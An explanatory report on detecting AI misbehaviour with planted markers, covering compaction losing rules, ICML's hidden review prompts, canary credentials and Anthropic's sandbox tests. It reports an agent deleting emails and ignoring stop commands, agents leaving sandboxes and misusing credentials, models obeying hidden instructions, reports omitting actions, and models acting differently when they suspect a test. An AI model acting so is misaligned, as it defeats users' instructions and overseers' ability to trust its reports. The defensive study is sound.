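Two findings carry over to the incident log. The low false alarm rate suggests that random strings can sit in a source without appearing in the output of a model that is following its instructions, although the tests had models of 3 to 8 billion parameters answer questions. The results for informed attackers also show that the absence of a forbidden marker can be weak evidence on its own. An engineer who plants such strings could have a second model copy them out of the log, and treat a failure to copy as a warning. The comparison is limited because CanaryRAG is designed to catch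 malicious questions about trusted passages, whereas the engineer trusts her question and suspects the passages. The parallel run would need to be tested on a contaminated log before anyone relied on it.

### How an agent can lose its own instructions

A model can also stop following its instructions without anyone interfering, because compaction can remove them from an agent's working history. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that the agent then sends the model only a summary of that history, so anything the summary omits no longer reaches the model in that session. Agents may compact before they reach the model's input limit, because models tend to reason worse over very long inputs.

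In that case, the agent both writes and reads the summary, and a human may never see it. If the user said at the start "ask before you delete anything" and the summary drops that sentence, the agent continues without the rule, and nothing in the summary shows that there was one.

This appears to have happened to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*). The agent started deleting emails anyway. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that it also ignored repeated commands to stop, and that Yue had to shut it down on the Mac mini where it was running.

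Yue blamed compaction. The same instruction had worked for weeks in a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered a compaction, and she wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process. Her account is plausible but not proven. Another user suggested that the agent might have had standing instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all those she could find but might have missed something, and that she hadn't figured this part out. Accounts of the damage also differ, since Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that the agents deleted the entire inbox, while the incident database describes an attempt to delete emails.

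The inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues recreates much the same situation under controlled conditions. When the user restated the rule in the first message after compaction, sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 in 100 to 13 in 100. The summary and the state of the mailbox were the same in both versions, so restating the rule helped. The agent still broke the rule in about one session in eight, even though the rule was in the user's latest message.

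### Measuring the loss

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the effect across nine rules and seven models. In each session, the user or a document set a rule, such as a ban on sending email outside the company. The agent then did a series of unrelated tasks and finally received a request for something the rule forbade. A program checked the agent's final action, for example the address on the email, so counting violations didn't depend on another model's judgement.

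No model broke a rule when it could see the full history. After a single compaction, the models broke a rule in 30 per cent of sessions. The rate ranged from 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 to 4 per cent for Gemini-3.5-flash and zero for GLM-5.1. Chen used a tight word limit for the summaries, which makes them more likely to lose a rule. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 per cent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 per cent.

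Chen then compared summaries that had kept the rule with summaries that had dropped it, including some from sessions in which an attacker had tried to interfere. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 cases where the summary kept it and in 38 per cent of the 315 cases where the summary dropped it. A model classified the summaries, and a keyword search gave the same result 83 per cent of the time, so the 90 and 315 totals are less certain than the count of violations.

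An experiment with GLM-5.1 supports the same explanation more directly. The model never broke the rule while reading the full history. It broke the rule 60 per cent of the time when given a summary that lacked it, and stopped when the rule was put back into the same summary. GLM-5.1's good record in the main test also depended on its summaries. When the model worked from summaries written by DeepSeek's model, it broke the rules in 53 per cent of sessions.

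An agent that has lost a rule may otherwise work as well as before. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) forced compaction on models with million-token context windows, at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, and their scores on long tasks barely changed. But the agents dropped more rules as compactions accumulated. In records of real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. A user who only checks whether the program runs would therefore not notice that these instructions were missing.

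### A fixed phrase in every reply

Some users give the agent a harmless habit, such as addressing them by an absurd name or beginning every reply with a particular symbol, so that they will notice if it stops. *Context Markers*, a page in an online collection of practices for programming with AI, recommends a four-leaf clover at the start of each reply as a sign that the model has read the ground rules. Other symbols show which role the agent is playing or which set of instructions it has loaded. A user who adds an important instruction mid-conversation can ask for an extra symbol to go with it.

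Suppose an agent writes the engineer a daily note on the incident log. She has told it to list every outage of more than an hour, never to alter an entry, and to head each note with the words "grey kettle". If the phrase appears on the 18th but not on the 19th, she has a reason to stop the agent, give it the instructions again and reread the latest notes. The phrase doesn't have to be secret here, because she is checking whether the agent has lost its instructions, not trying to catch an attacker.

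The phrase is a sensible warning because the instruction to use it concerns how the agent works, and *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found that this kind of instruction is most at risk. A requirement about the content of the notes might well outlast the phrase. The phrase can also disappear for innocent reasons, such as when somebody asks the agent for only a table.

A warning in a reply helps only if somebody reads it in time. Yue had to run to her Mac mini to stop an agent that was already working on her inbox, and a missing clover would have been little help unless a program had been checking for it. SkillsIndex, a website about tools for agents, suggests putting the marker in a fixed field of the output, where a script can check it and stop the job. It also suggests having the agent increase a number by one each turn. A skipped or repeated number then shows that the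 agent has lost its place. The counter is somewhat harder to keep up by habit than a symbol that never changes.

### Why a surviving phrase doesn't prove that the other rules survived

Suppose the engineer gives the agent ten rules as well as the phrase, and each has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a compaction, roughly what Wang and colleagues found for their shorter histories. If the summary keeps or drops each one independently, the chance that all ten rules survive is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, whether or not the phrase does. If the summary always keeps or drops the phrase and the rules together, all ten rules survive whenever the phrase does. Real summaries presumably fall somewhere in between, but nobody has measured where.

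In Chen's results, compaction affected some rules more than others. The table gives the increase in violations after compaction, in percentage points, pooled over the seven models.

| Rule | Increase in violations |
|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | 67 |
| Send no email outside the company | 62 |
| Don't send status reports by email | 43 |
| Don't spend more than $100 | 43 |
| Run database commands only in the approved region | 33 |
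| Don't delete production data | 14 |
| Don't read a private login key | 10 |
| Don't disclose a customer's social security number | 0 |
| Don't switch off audit logging | 0 |

Each figure rests on only 21 sessions before compaction and 21 after, so the smaller gaps may be chance. The wide gap between the company's own rules and the last four is more informative. The zeros show that an agent can go on behaving properly in one respect after it has lost the instruction. They don't show that the last four rules survived, because models often refuse to leak a social security number even if nobody has told them not to. A fixed phrase at least avoids this problem, since no model would write "grey kettle" without being told to.

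But the model might write the phrase by imitation. Compaction often replaces only the older part of a history, and if the latest replies all begin with "grey kettle", the model can continue the pattern without the instruction that started it. A phrase is also far easier to obey than a rule that calls for judgement. SkillsIndex warns that some models keep writing the phrase while they get worse at following harder instructions. It offers no measurements, but the warning is credible because some agents in the inbox experiment broke a rule they had just read.

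The phrase may also reach the model by a safer route than the rules it is supposed to stand for. When Chen put rules in the system message, a block of instructions that many agents preserve word for word, compaction caused no additional violations. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 points when the same rules came from the user in conversation, by 45 when they came from the agent's stored memory and by 33 when they came from a tool's output. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code can write standing instructions in a file that the model reads at the start of every session. If the engineer puts the phrase in that file but types "never alter an entry" into the chat, each new session will load the phrase without the rule.

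Whoever writes the instructions should put the phrase and the rules in the same place. If one rule matters most, they should also attach a separate marker to it, such as a tick, in the same sentence. Even then, a summariser can keep "begin with a tick" and drop the clause that explains what the tick is for.

A more reliable method is to look for the rules themselves. A program can compare the compacted history with a stored list of rules before the agent continues. Chen went further and had the program put the rules back word for word after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens, and violations in the main test returned to zero, although Chen also reports conditions in which simple versions of the method still fail.

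## What happened when conferences hid phrases in papers to catch machine-written reviews?

The largest documented use of planted phrases in model-generated text comes from academic peer review. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received more than 24,000 papers and hid an instruction in them telling any language model that read a paper to put two particular phrases in its review. The phrases are forbidden markers, because a reviewer who has promised not to use a model should not produce them. They show that a model helped write the review, but not whether anybody altered the review afterwards or whether it missed a flaw in the paper.

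The engineer with the incident log already knows that a model wrote her page, but she can still learn from the conferences how often models obey instructions hidden in a document and how to choose a marker that almost never appears by chance.

### A random phrase and a hidden instruction

ICML based its method on one that Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) developed in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. For each review, the organisers draw a phrase at random from a long list and hide an instruction in the paper's PDF that tells a model to use that phrase. If a reviewer uploads the PDF to a chatbot and pastes the answer into the review form, the phrase appears in the review, and a program can find it by checking each review for its assigned phrase.

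The researchers tested openings, technical terms and invented citations. An opening such as "This paper explores the key aspect" has five parts, with 2, 5, 5, 4 and 6 options, for 1,200 combinations. For the technical terms, they collected the keywords of papers submitted to another machine learning conference, ICLR 2024, and kept the 1,000 rarest. An invented citation, such as "Following Delgado et al. (2017), this paper", combines one of 9,999 common American surnames with one of 11 years, for 109,989 possible citations.

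The simplest way to hide the instruction is white text on the white background of the last page. Rao and colleagues also used a font that displays letters as other symbols, so a person sees different text from what the software extracts. Neither method works on models that read a page as an image, so for these the researchers wrote the instruction in French in small print. With two older open models, they searched for strings of apparent gibberish that made the model produce the citation, and the final strings worked in 85 to 100 per cent of reviews. But the search requires access to a model's internal calculations, which the companies behind the popular chatbots don't provide.

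### How often models wrote the phrase

The table gives the results for white text. The ranges in the third column cover four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and those in the last column cover three.

| Phrase | Number on the list | Reviews that contained it | Marked reviews that kept it after a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1,200 | 80–96% | 0% |
| Technical term | 1,000 | 45–95% | 81–95% |
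| Invented citation | 109,989 | 95–100% | 94–100% |

Invented citations worked best, appearing in 98.6 per cent of reviews on average. They also survived when the researchers asked another model to paraphrase the review, because a paraphrase changes the wording but tends to keep names and dates. None of the openings survived, since they were only wording. In the journal version, Rao and colleagues added that a reviewer who proofreads carefully may notice and delete the fake reference.

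The success rate also depended on how the instruction was hidden. With the altered font, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash used the invented citation in only 3 per cent of reviews. The French instruction produced the citation in 92 to 97 per cent of reviews but almost never the right technical term, probably because the models translated it. Moving the instruction from the last page to the middle of the paper, in case a reviewer cut off the end, lowered the success rate too. The citation appeared in 46 per cent of reviews in one such test with the altered font.

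These models are now old, but ICML's organisers ran their own tests shortly before the 2026 submission deadline. Their blog post, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), reported that most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 per cent of the time.

For the engineer, that figure measures a weakness. The models obeyed an instruction in a document they were only supposed to assess, and they might do the same with her log, which contains text from outsiders. The figure may overstate her risk, because an instruction to report that all backups succeeded contradicts the rest of the log, while an instruction to open with a certain citation hardly conflicts with writing a review. If developers train models to ignore such instructions, her summaries will become safer, but the conferences will catch fewer reviewers.

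### Why a reviewer's style doesn't affect the false alarm rate

Software that looks for typical machine phrasing will repeatedly flag the same person by mistake if they happen to write that way. Past reviews are also a poor guide to future ones, because people pick up new habits, some of them from reading text that models wrote.

Drawing the phrase at random avoids this, because the organisers can limit accidental matches without knowing how people usually write. Suppose a reviewer starts every review with "This paper addresses the problem", one of the 1,200 openings. The organisers draw an opening without regard to who will review the paper, so the chance that they draw hers is 1 in 1,200. A reviewer who never uses any of the listed openings cannot match.

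In general, let W be the number of phrases on the list, and let v be the number of them that appear in a review written without a model. The draw doesn't depend on the review, so the chance that the drawn phrase is among those v is v/W. If the phrase must appear at a fixed place, such as the beginning, v is at most 1 and the false alarm rate is at most 1/W. If the phrase may appear anywhere, a review could contain many phrases from the list, so the test does not flag any review that contains more than a set number k of them. The false alarm rate is then at most k/W.

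The limit matters most for technical terms. Reviews from ICLR 2021, written before ChatGPT existed, contained an average of 4.6 of the 1,000 terms, so a term drawn at random should appear by accident in about 0.46 per cent of the reviews. When Rao and colleagues tried it, about 0.4 per cent matched.

All of this assumes that the random choice of phrase doesn't affect the review. A person who finds the hidden text and quotes it in the review breaks that assumption, so somebody has to read each flagged review. The engineer can also draw the words of her marker, such as "cobalt heron", at random from a long list, so that her summariser's usual phrasing can't raise the rate of accidental matches.

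### Testing thousands of reviews at once

A false alarm rate of 1 in 1,200 would lead to about eight wrongful accusations in a batch of 10,000 reviews. Conference organisers therefore need to limit the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of flagging at least one human-written review in the batch.

The standard method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error equally among the tests. If the organisers accept a 5 per cent risk across 10,000 reviews, the threshold for each review is 0.05/10,000, or 1 in 200,000. With 109,989 possible citations, the probability of a chance match is at best 1 in 109,989, which is above that threshold. The corrected test would therefore flag nobody, not even a reviewer who used the exact citation the organisers had planted. A refinement called the Holm–Bonferroni method also fails, because its first step applies the same threshold.

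Rao and colleagues noticed that this wastes most of the permitted error. A human review that contains no phrase from the list cannot cause a false alarm, and in the ICLR 2021 batch about 97 per cent of reviews contained none of the citations. Their test begins by counting, before anyone looks at the draws, how often any listed phrase occurs in any review. Call the total M. If the first review contains v₁ listed phrases, the second v₂ and so on, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most

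v₁/W + v₂/W + … = M/W.

To keep this chance below α, the organisers need M to be no greater than αW. They can then flag every review that contains its own phrase, with no further correction. The sum doesn't require the draws to be independent, so it also holds when all reviewers of a paper receive the same phrase.

For invented citations and a permitted risk of 1 per cent, the limit αW is about 1,100. The 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021 contained roughly 320 listed citations, and Rao and colleagues added 100 machine-written reviews with one planted citation each. The total of about 420 was well within the limit, and the test caught all 100 machine-written reviews.

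When M is too large, the program leaves out reviews that contain many listed phrases, or phrases that occur in many reviews, until the rest fits. It must do this without knowing the draws, since otherwise it could keep exactly the reviews that match, and the limit on false alarms would no longer hold. These omissions reduce the number of machine-written reviews the test can catch. With 1,200 openings and a 1 per cent risk, the limit is 12 occurrences, but about 120 of the human reviews began with a listed opening. After the cuts, the test caught 6 of the 100 machine-written reviews. With technical terms instead of openings, it caught none.

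The family-wise test wrongly flagged no reviews in the ICLR 2021 batch or among 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024. Some of the 2024 reviewers may have used a model, but their papers contained no planted instruction, so any match would have been accidental. The openings blended in perfectly but were nearly useless in a large batch, so having a long list of possible phrases matters more than making the phrase inconspicuous.

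### The 497 rejected papers at ICML 2026

In 2026, ICML had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. The conservative policy banned it entirely, while the permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or write the review. Everyone under the conservative policy had agreed to it, because the organisers assigned it only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either.

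The organisers built a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two for each paper. A review counted as a match only if it contained both, and a person then read every match to check that the reviewer wasn't just mentioning the hidden text. Agarwal and colleagues reported 795 confirmed matches, from 506 reviewers who had been barred from using models. The organisers removed the 51 reviewers who had used a model in more than half of their reviews, and deleted all the reviews they had written.

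Reviewers who had submitted their own papers received the heaviest penalty. ICML requires many authors to review in return for having their work considered, and 398 of the 506 were reviewing on those terms. The organisers rejected 497 papers connected with them, about 2 per cent of all submissions, regardless of scientific merit. The rejections also affected their co-authors, which is one reason a false accusation would have done so much harm.

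Agarwal and colleagues made no claim about the quality of the flagged reviews or the intentions behind them. They warned that the check was easy to get around, especially because it had been publicly known for almost the whole review period. They expected it to catch only some of the most careless cases, in which a reviewer gives a model the file and pastes its answer straight into the form.

### Why the stated error rate exceeds the odds for one pair

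After 497 rejections, the organisers updated their post on 26 March with a family-wise error rate of 0.0001, meaning a 1 in 10,000 chance of having flagged even one innocent review under the conservative policy. That looks surprisingly high because the same post gives the chance of drawing any particular pair of phrases as less than one in ten billion.

The number of reviews explains part of the gap. A list of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion pairs, and the conservative policy covered roughly 53,000 reviews. If each review contained exactly one listed pair, the chance of at least one false alarm across all the reviews would be at most 53,000 in 14.4 billion, or about 1 in 270,000. The stated rate is 27 times higher.

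The post gives no calculation, but the test by Rao and colleagues suggests where the rest comes from. A review can contain several listed phrases by accident, and any two of them might be the pair that the organisers drew. A review with m listed phrases contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so eight phrases make 28 pairs. If all 53,000 reviews contained eight, there would be about 1.5 million pairs, and 1.5 million divided by 14.4 billion is about 0.0001. Eight was chosen here to produce that result, and real reviews would vary, but it is plausible if the list consists of ordinary phrases that reviewers use anyway.

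Requiring two phrases keeps the rate so low. With a single phrase and eight listed phrases per review, the same calculation would give about 2.5 expected false alarms (53,000 × 8/170,000).

### How much model use the phrases missed

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, later compared the flags with other evidence from the same conference. The 795 flagged reviews made up about 1.5 per cent of those under the ban. In an anonymous survey, 165 of 732 reviewers under the ban (22.5 per cent) admitted using a model, even though the survey excluded those the organisers had caught.

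The gap is wider under the permissive policy, where the organisers ran the same test without punishing anybody. It flagged about 2.9 per cent of some 34,000 reviews, while 91.5 per cent of the surveyed reviewers said they had used a model. The test would miss much of that use. The hidden phrases won't appear if a reviewer asks a model to explain a proof and then writes the review alone, or has a model polish their own paragraphs without showing it the paper.

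Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a program that classifies text as human-written or machine-generated. It classified only 52 per cent of the reviews of papers under the conservative policy as fully human-written, compared with 37 per cent under the permissive policy. Pangram makes mistakes, and the survey respondents were volunteers, so neither the Pangram results nor the survey reliably measures how many reviewers broke the rules. Still, both suggest a rate so far above 1.5 per cent that the planted phrases must have missed most of the forbidden use.

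A flag is therefore strong evidence that a reviewer used a model, but the lack of a flag is very weak evidence that the reviewer didn't. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) draws the same distinction for a similar trap in homework. A teacher hides the instruction in an assignment, but a student who retypes the question by hand won't copy the instruction, so a missing marker doesn't prove that the student did the work.

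### The dispute at NeurIPS

Later in 2026, a second large conference, NeurIPS, also hid prompts in the papers it sent to reviewers. Its main-track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) forbids reviewers to share submissions with "unsanctioned LLMs" because the papers are confidential. The rule does not exclude approved models, and NeurIPS was testing sanctioned assistance for main-track reviewers at the same time, according to its guidelines for another track, where reviewers may not use models at all.

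The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reported that several reviewers had found the prompts and objected. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, called the practice "a trap that presumes bad faith." He said it damages the trust that reviewing depends on, and that a conference cannot build a healthy reviewing culture while treating its reviewers as suspects. He would rather discuss how reviewers should use AI than prohibit it.

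The trap can also harm authors who have done nothing wrong. Auer sometimes converts papers to Word documents, which made the hidden text visible. He assumed that the authors had planted it and at first rejected the paper. He withdrew the accusation only after he found a prompt in a second paper and saw other reviewers discussing the prompts on Reddit. His suspicion was reasonable, because some authors do hide instructions that ask a model for a favourable review, and the NeurIPS handbook forbids authors to attempt prompt injection. The organising committee told The Transmitter that it was writing to every reviewer who noticed the prompts to ask them not to penalise the papers. It could not write to reviewers who rejected a paper because of a prompt but didn't mention it, and Auer suspects there were some.

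Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, objected on different grounds, calling hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that might filter out some bad reviews but would leave the larger problems of peer review unsolved. She said reviewers get too much of the blame because they are the part of the system where failure is visible.

Nihar Shah, who helped to develop the method and was ICML's scientific integrity chair, defended it as "viable and feasible". He told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of colleagues who pasted in machine-written reviews without making any effort. Shah has a stake in the method, but an earlier post on the Blog of the APA had also made a moral case for it. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) suggested that a covert marker such as a made-up citation might be the most ethical defence against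 machine-written reviews, compared with the hidden prompts that authors use to win a better verdict.

Nobody outside NeurIPS can yet say how reliable its version is. The committee declined to discuss the prompts in detail, saying that this would make them less effective. Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in her own submission. If the phrases were also the same, the guarantee that Rao and colleagues proved would not apply. The Transmitter gave one of the phrases as "The claims of the paper", which plenty of people might write unprompted. A common phrase does little harm if the organisers draw at random from a long list, because they will seldom draw it for a reviewer who happens to use it. If they planted it in every paper, it would match every innocent reviewer who used it.

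The ICML experiment gives some support to people who doubt the ban is worth enforcing. Kim and colleagues reported that random assignment to the conservative or the permissive policy made almost no difference to papers' scores or chances of acceptance. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7 per cent longer. But the experiment compared two policies that many reviewers broke, and it didn't address the objection that uploading a paper breaches confidentiality.

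Several survey respondents praised ICML's planted phrases but considered them "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models could find ways around them. A recurring proposal was for the conference to provide its own approved model and log how reviewers use it. This would not require hidden text, but a reviewer could still paste the paper into a different model.

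## What can canary credentials show about an agent's report of its own work?

When an agent has tools, its final report summarises what it did as well as what it read, and the user often has no other record of the work. A canary credential is a decoy that provides a second record of one kind of action. If the agent uses it, a service outside the agent's reach records the use, and the user can compare that record with the report.

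### From a planted key to an alert

Suppose the engineer replaces her summariser with an agent that can open files and run commands on the log server. The agent reads the 200 entries, looks up details in other files, and writes the page for the head of operations, along with a short report on how it did the work. In a folder beside the log, the engineer saves a file named "backup-admin.old" containing a realistic Amazon cloud account key that gives no access to anything.

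The security executive Lenny Zeltser explains in *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* how to get such a key for free from Canarytokens, a service run by the company Thinkst. The user picks a type of decoy, such as a key, a web link or a document, and gives an address for alerts. The service generates a decoy with a unique value. If anyone tries the key on Amazon's cloud, the attempt appears in Thinkst's logs there, and Thinkst sends an alert. Depending on the type of decoy, the alert gives the time of the attempt, the network address it came from, its approximate location and the name the program gave for itself.

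The agent might be able to delete its command history on the log server, but it can't delete a record that Thinkst holds. Alerts for Amazon keys can take 2 to 30 minutes to arrive, so the engineer should wait at least half an hour after the agent finishes before she concludes anything from not receiving an alert.

A decoy document sends an alert when somebody opens it, so an agent searching a folder for details of an outage could set it off innocently. A canary key sends an alert only when somebody tries to use it, so the agent can read every file in the folder without triggering it.

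### Comparing the alerts with the report

The engineer creates a new key for each run and tells the agent to list in its report every credential and outside system it used. Without that instruction, the agent could reasonably omit the key as unimportant, just as a summariser without a coverage rule can skip a minor outage.

Suppose the agent works from 14:05 to 14:50 and reports that it read the log, wrote the page and used no credentials. At 14:58 the engineer receives an alert that somebody tried the key at 14:31 from the log server's network address. If only this run had access to the key, the agent's claim that it used no credentials is false. She can establish this without reading the agent's reasoning or questioning it.

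| Alert log | Agent's report | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Key used at 14:31 | Mentions the use | The agent used a key it didn't need and disclosed it |
| Key used at 14:31 | Doesn't mention it | The report omits something the agent did |
| No use recorded | Mentions a use | The alert is late or failed, or the report is wrong |
| No use recorded | Doesn't mention one | The two agree about this key only |

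The second row is a proven omission, because the agent was explicitly told to list credentials and an outside record shows that it used one. A planted outage that is missing from the page, by contrast, might have been left out in ordinary summarising.

The proof holds only if nobody else had the key. If colleagues also use the folder, the alert shows only that somebody on that server tried the key, the same problem Elections Alberta had with its leaked voter list. The engineer can avoid this by giving each run its own temporary copy of the folder, with its own key, and deleting the copy afterwards.

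### Actions that never touch the decoy

Suppose the agent caused the failed backup in entry 137 when it moved some files during an earlier job. It now deletes the entry, using the file access it needs for its work, and reports that the month had 29 long outages. The alert log is empty because the agent has not used the key. The report mentions no credentials, so it agrees with the log.

Even an agent that misuses credentials may pick a real one. If the server holds r real keys and d decoys, and the agent tries one at random, the chance that it picks a decoy is d/(d + r). With three real keys, that chance is 25 per cent for one decoy, 50 per cent for three and 75 per cent for nine. But an agent will probably try the key whose name best fits its task rather than choose at random, so the engineer should name the decoys after systems that the agent might try to reach.

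An alert also doesn't show why the agent used the key. *Honeypots for AI Agents*, a post on a personal blog, describes three kinds of agent that might use a decoy, including one compromised through a malicious add-on, and points out that all three behave the same way. On the log server, the agent might have followed an instruction to try the key that was hidden in a customer's error message, or it might have assumed the key was part of its job.

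The omission from the report also has several possible causes. If the agent used the key early in a long session, compaction may have removed that step from its history before it wrote the report. The report would still be false, but the agent would have had no record of the step to disclose.

### How often Claude reached for planted material

How much a decoy can reveal depends on how often agents reach for things outside their task. Anthropic measured this in Siren, an evaluation it announced on 24 November 2026. Its researchers Oscar O'Rahilly and Darya Kaviani gave Claude models routine maintenance jobs in 26 sandboxes, closed environments with limited files, tools and network access. They deliberately weakened the sandboxes and placed something useful for the job outside, such as a login credential or a file. Some jobs could not be finished from inside. Messages called the job urgent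 or pressed the agent to look everywhere, but none gave it permission to leave the sandbox.

According to the French technology site Clubic, six models went through more than 1,700 scenarios without the safeguards of the commercial versions. The four newest (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) looked at what was outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios, and misused it in 0.6 to 1.6 per cent. Misuse here means doing something that any reasonable reading of the task forbids. The older Mythos 5.1 misused it in 12.7 per cent of scenarios and Mythos 5 in 25.8 per cent.

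Some press reports blurred the two measures. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reported that the newest models fell for the trap in 0.6 to 1.6 per cent of cases, but according to Anthropic's announcement, which the article reproduces, they looked outside in 21 to 32 per cent. A canary key that sends an alert only when used would have sent none in most of the cases where a new model looked outside.

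Clubic reported that in a typical case of misuse, the agent read a credential and used it to run a command because it had concluded that its task allowed this. The researchers took this as a sign that the model put its task ahead of security. If such an agent triggered an alert, an engineer would be right to conclude that it had misused the credential but wrong to infer that it had planned to deceive her.

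The low rates for the newest models may not hold in ordinary work, because those models raised the possibility of a test in 43 to 67 per cent of scenarios. The two older models did so in 29 and 36 per cent. The researchers don't know whether suspicion or training made the newer models more careful. According to a Russian press report, *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), O'Rahilly also said that other Anthropic experiments had suggested the opposite, that Claude may keep to limits better when it believes a situation is real.

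Anthropic was testing its own products and has a commercial interest in showing that the new ones behave better. It did publish the poor results for Mythos 5, a model it had already released.

The models went outside the sandbox 68 to 96 per cent less often when the researchers described it to them and added six rules, including one to stop and tell someone if a task needed access the agent didn't have. Even with the rules, the newest models still went outside in about 2 per cent of scenarios or less, and Mythos 5 did so in nearly a quarter. In a separate test, a tool for reporting a weakness to the people in charge of the sandbox lowered the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points. If the engineer writes "use only the log folder, and tell me if you need anything else", she should get fewer alerts, and any she does get will be harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

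These rates all measure actions. They don't show how often an agent that misused a credential left the misuse out of its report, which is the rate the engineer most wants to know.

### Fifty-nine runs of an attack tool

Agents that are looking for a way into a system touch decoys far more often. ARTEX is a tool that uses several AI agents to break into computer systems. The attacker sets the target, and the agents plan the steps. In *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, Tracebit, a company that sells canaries, reported running a variant of the tool 59 times in a replica of an Amazon cloud environment, with six models. The agents touched a canary in every run. The median time to the first touch was between about one and a half and just over four minutes for five of the models, and 12 minutes and 36 seconds for GPT-6 Astra.

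If the 59 runs were independent, a true miss rate of 5 per cent would give 59 hits in a row about one time in 20 (0.95^59 ≈ 0.05), so the data are consistent with any miss rate up to about 5 per cent. This estimate applies only to the environment that Tracebit designed and filled with its own decoys.

The runs also included nine traps that the company calls context bombs, which are meant to mislead or delay attacking agents. One was a fake security report that labelled vulnerable machines as decoys. The comparison runs had neither canaries nor context bombs, so they can't show how quickly agents would have touched the canaries without the context bombs. In July, Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) described earlier tests of such traps in which the canary alerts also went off in every case. Those researchers had not yet tested models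 with their safety training removed.

The result doesn't apply well to an agent that writes a summary. An attacking agent searches for credentials because it needs them, and the more widely it searches, the more decoys it finds. An agent that condenses a fault log doesn't need credentials, and Siren suggests that recent Claude models rarely misuse one even when it would help with the task. The Tracebit runs are better evidence of what happens when an outsider's instruction turns the engineer's agent into an attacker, which might then try the key within minutes.

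### Crawlers that took different tokens home

Researchers have also used planted data to check companies' statements about their own software. Chatbots that search the web depend on crawlers, programs that collect pages. A crawler identifies itself to websites by name, and many companies publish their crawlers' names so that site owners can block them. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, tested whether the published names matched the crawlers that supplied each chatbot.

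Researchers built 20 websites about invented people and companies. Each page had ten blanks, for details such as a home town or a favourite food, and the server filled them with different random values for each visitor. It told visitors apart by the name they gave and the network they came from. One crawler might read that Alice was from New York and another that she was from Los Angeles. After two months, they asked 22 chatbots about the people and companies. If a chatbot answered "Los Angeles", its information had probably come through the second crawler.

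A chatbot might also produce a planted value by chance, so Seiden and colleagues ignored any crawler for which they had found only one token on one site. They put the chance of two coincidental matches at around one in a million, but that is for one particular visitor, and a site had 592 distinct visitors on average. If a chatbot guessed two values at random from a pool of 4,761, the smallest the researchers used, the chance that both belonged to the same visitor would be about 592/4,761², or one in 38,000, which is still low. The researchers also discarded words that formed part of a longer token, and numbers, because chatbots round them and mention unrelated ones.

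Eighteen of the 22 chatbots returned tokens. The sites had given many of these tokens to crawlers that the companies acknowledge, such as OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot, which suggests that the method works. But six chatbots returned tokens that the sites had given only to visitors posing as ordinary web browsers. Moonshot AI's Kimi appeared to rotate through a long list of browser names. Ten chatbots relied on search engines' crawlers. Some of these arrangements were public, such as Claude's use of Brave, but others were not, such as the use of Google's crawler data by Perplexity and by Alibaba's Qwen.

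The researchers then took half the sites offline and put up a notice on the other half asking all crawlers to stay away. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept returning content from both groups of sites, probably using stored copies. The crawlers had collected the pages before the notice went up, so this doesn't show that any of them ignored it.

Tokens can be used to check a company's list of crawlers, much as the alert log is used to check an agent's report. A token in an answer shows that the content came by a certain route, even if the company's list omits that route. It doesn't show that the company meant to hide the route, since the list may cover only the crawlers the company runs itself. The results show nothing about the sources of the four chatbots that returned no tokens.

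The engineer could adapt the method to check which file her agent read. Suppose the agent reports that it worked from the full log, but the folder also contains a digest by the night shift. She plants the same invented outage in both files, naming the technician as Orrell in the log and Tamsin in the digest, and requires the page to give technicians' names. If the page names Tamsin, the agent took that line from the digest. Orrell would show that it took the line from the log, though it may still have taken others from the digest. A name works better than a duration here because the chatbots often rounded numbers.

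### Links that set off their own alerts

An alert is evidence of misconduct only if nothing legitimate triggers the decoy. In *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, Zeltser calls links the noisiest decoys, because people click on them and automated programs fetch any address they come across. His examples of such programs are document indexers and the CI runners that build and test code after each change. If the engineer put a decoy link in entry 88, the company's internal search engine might visit it, and she could mistake that visit for the agent's.

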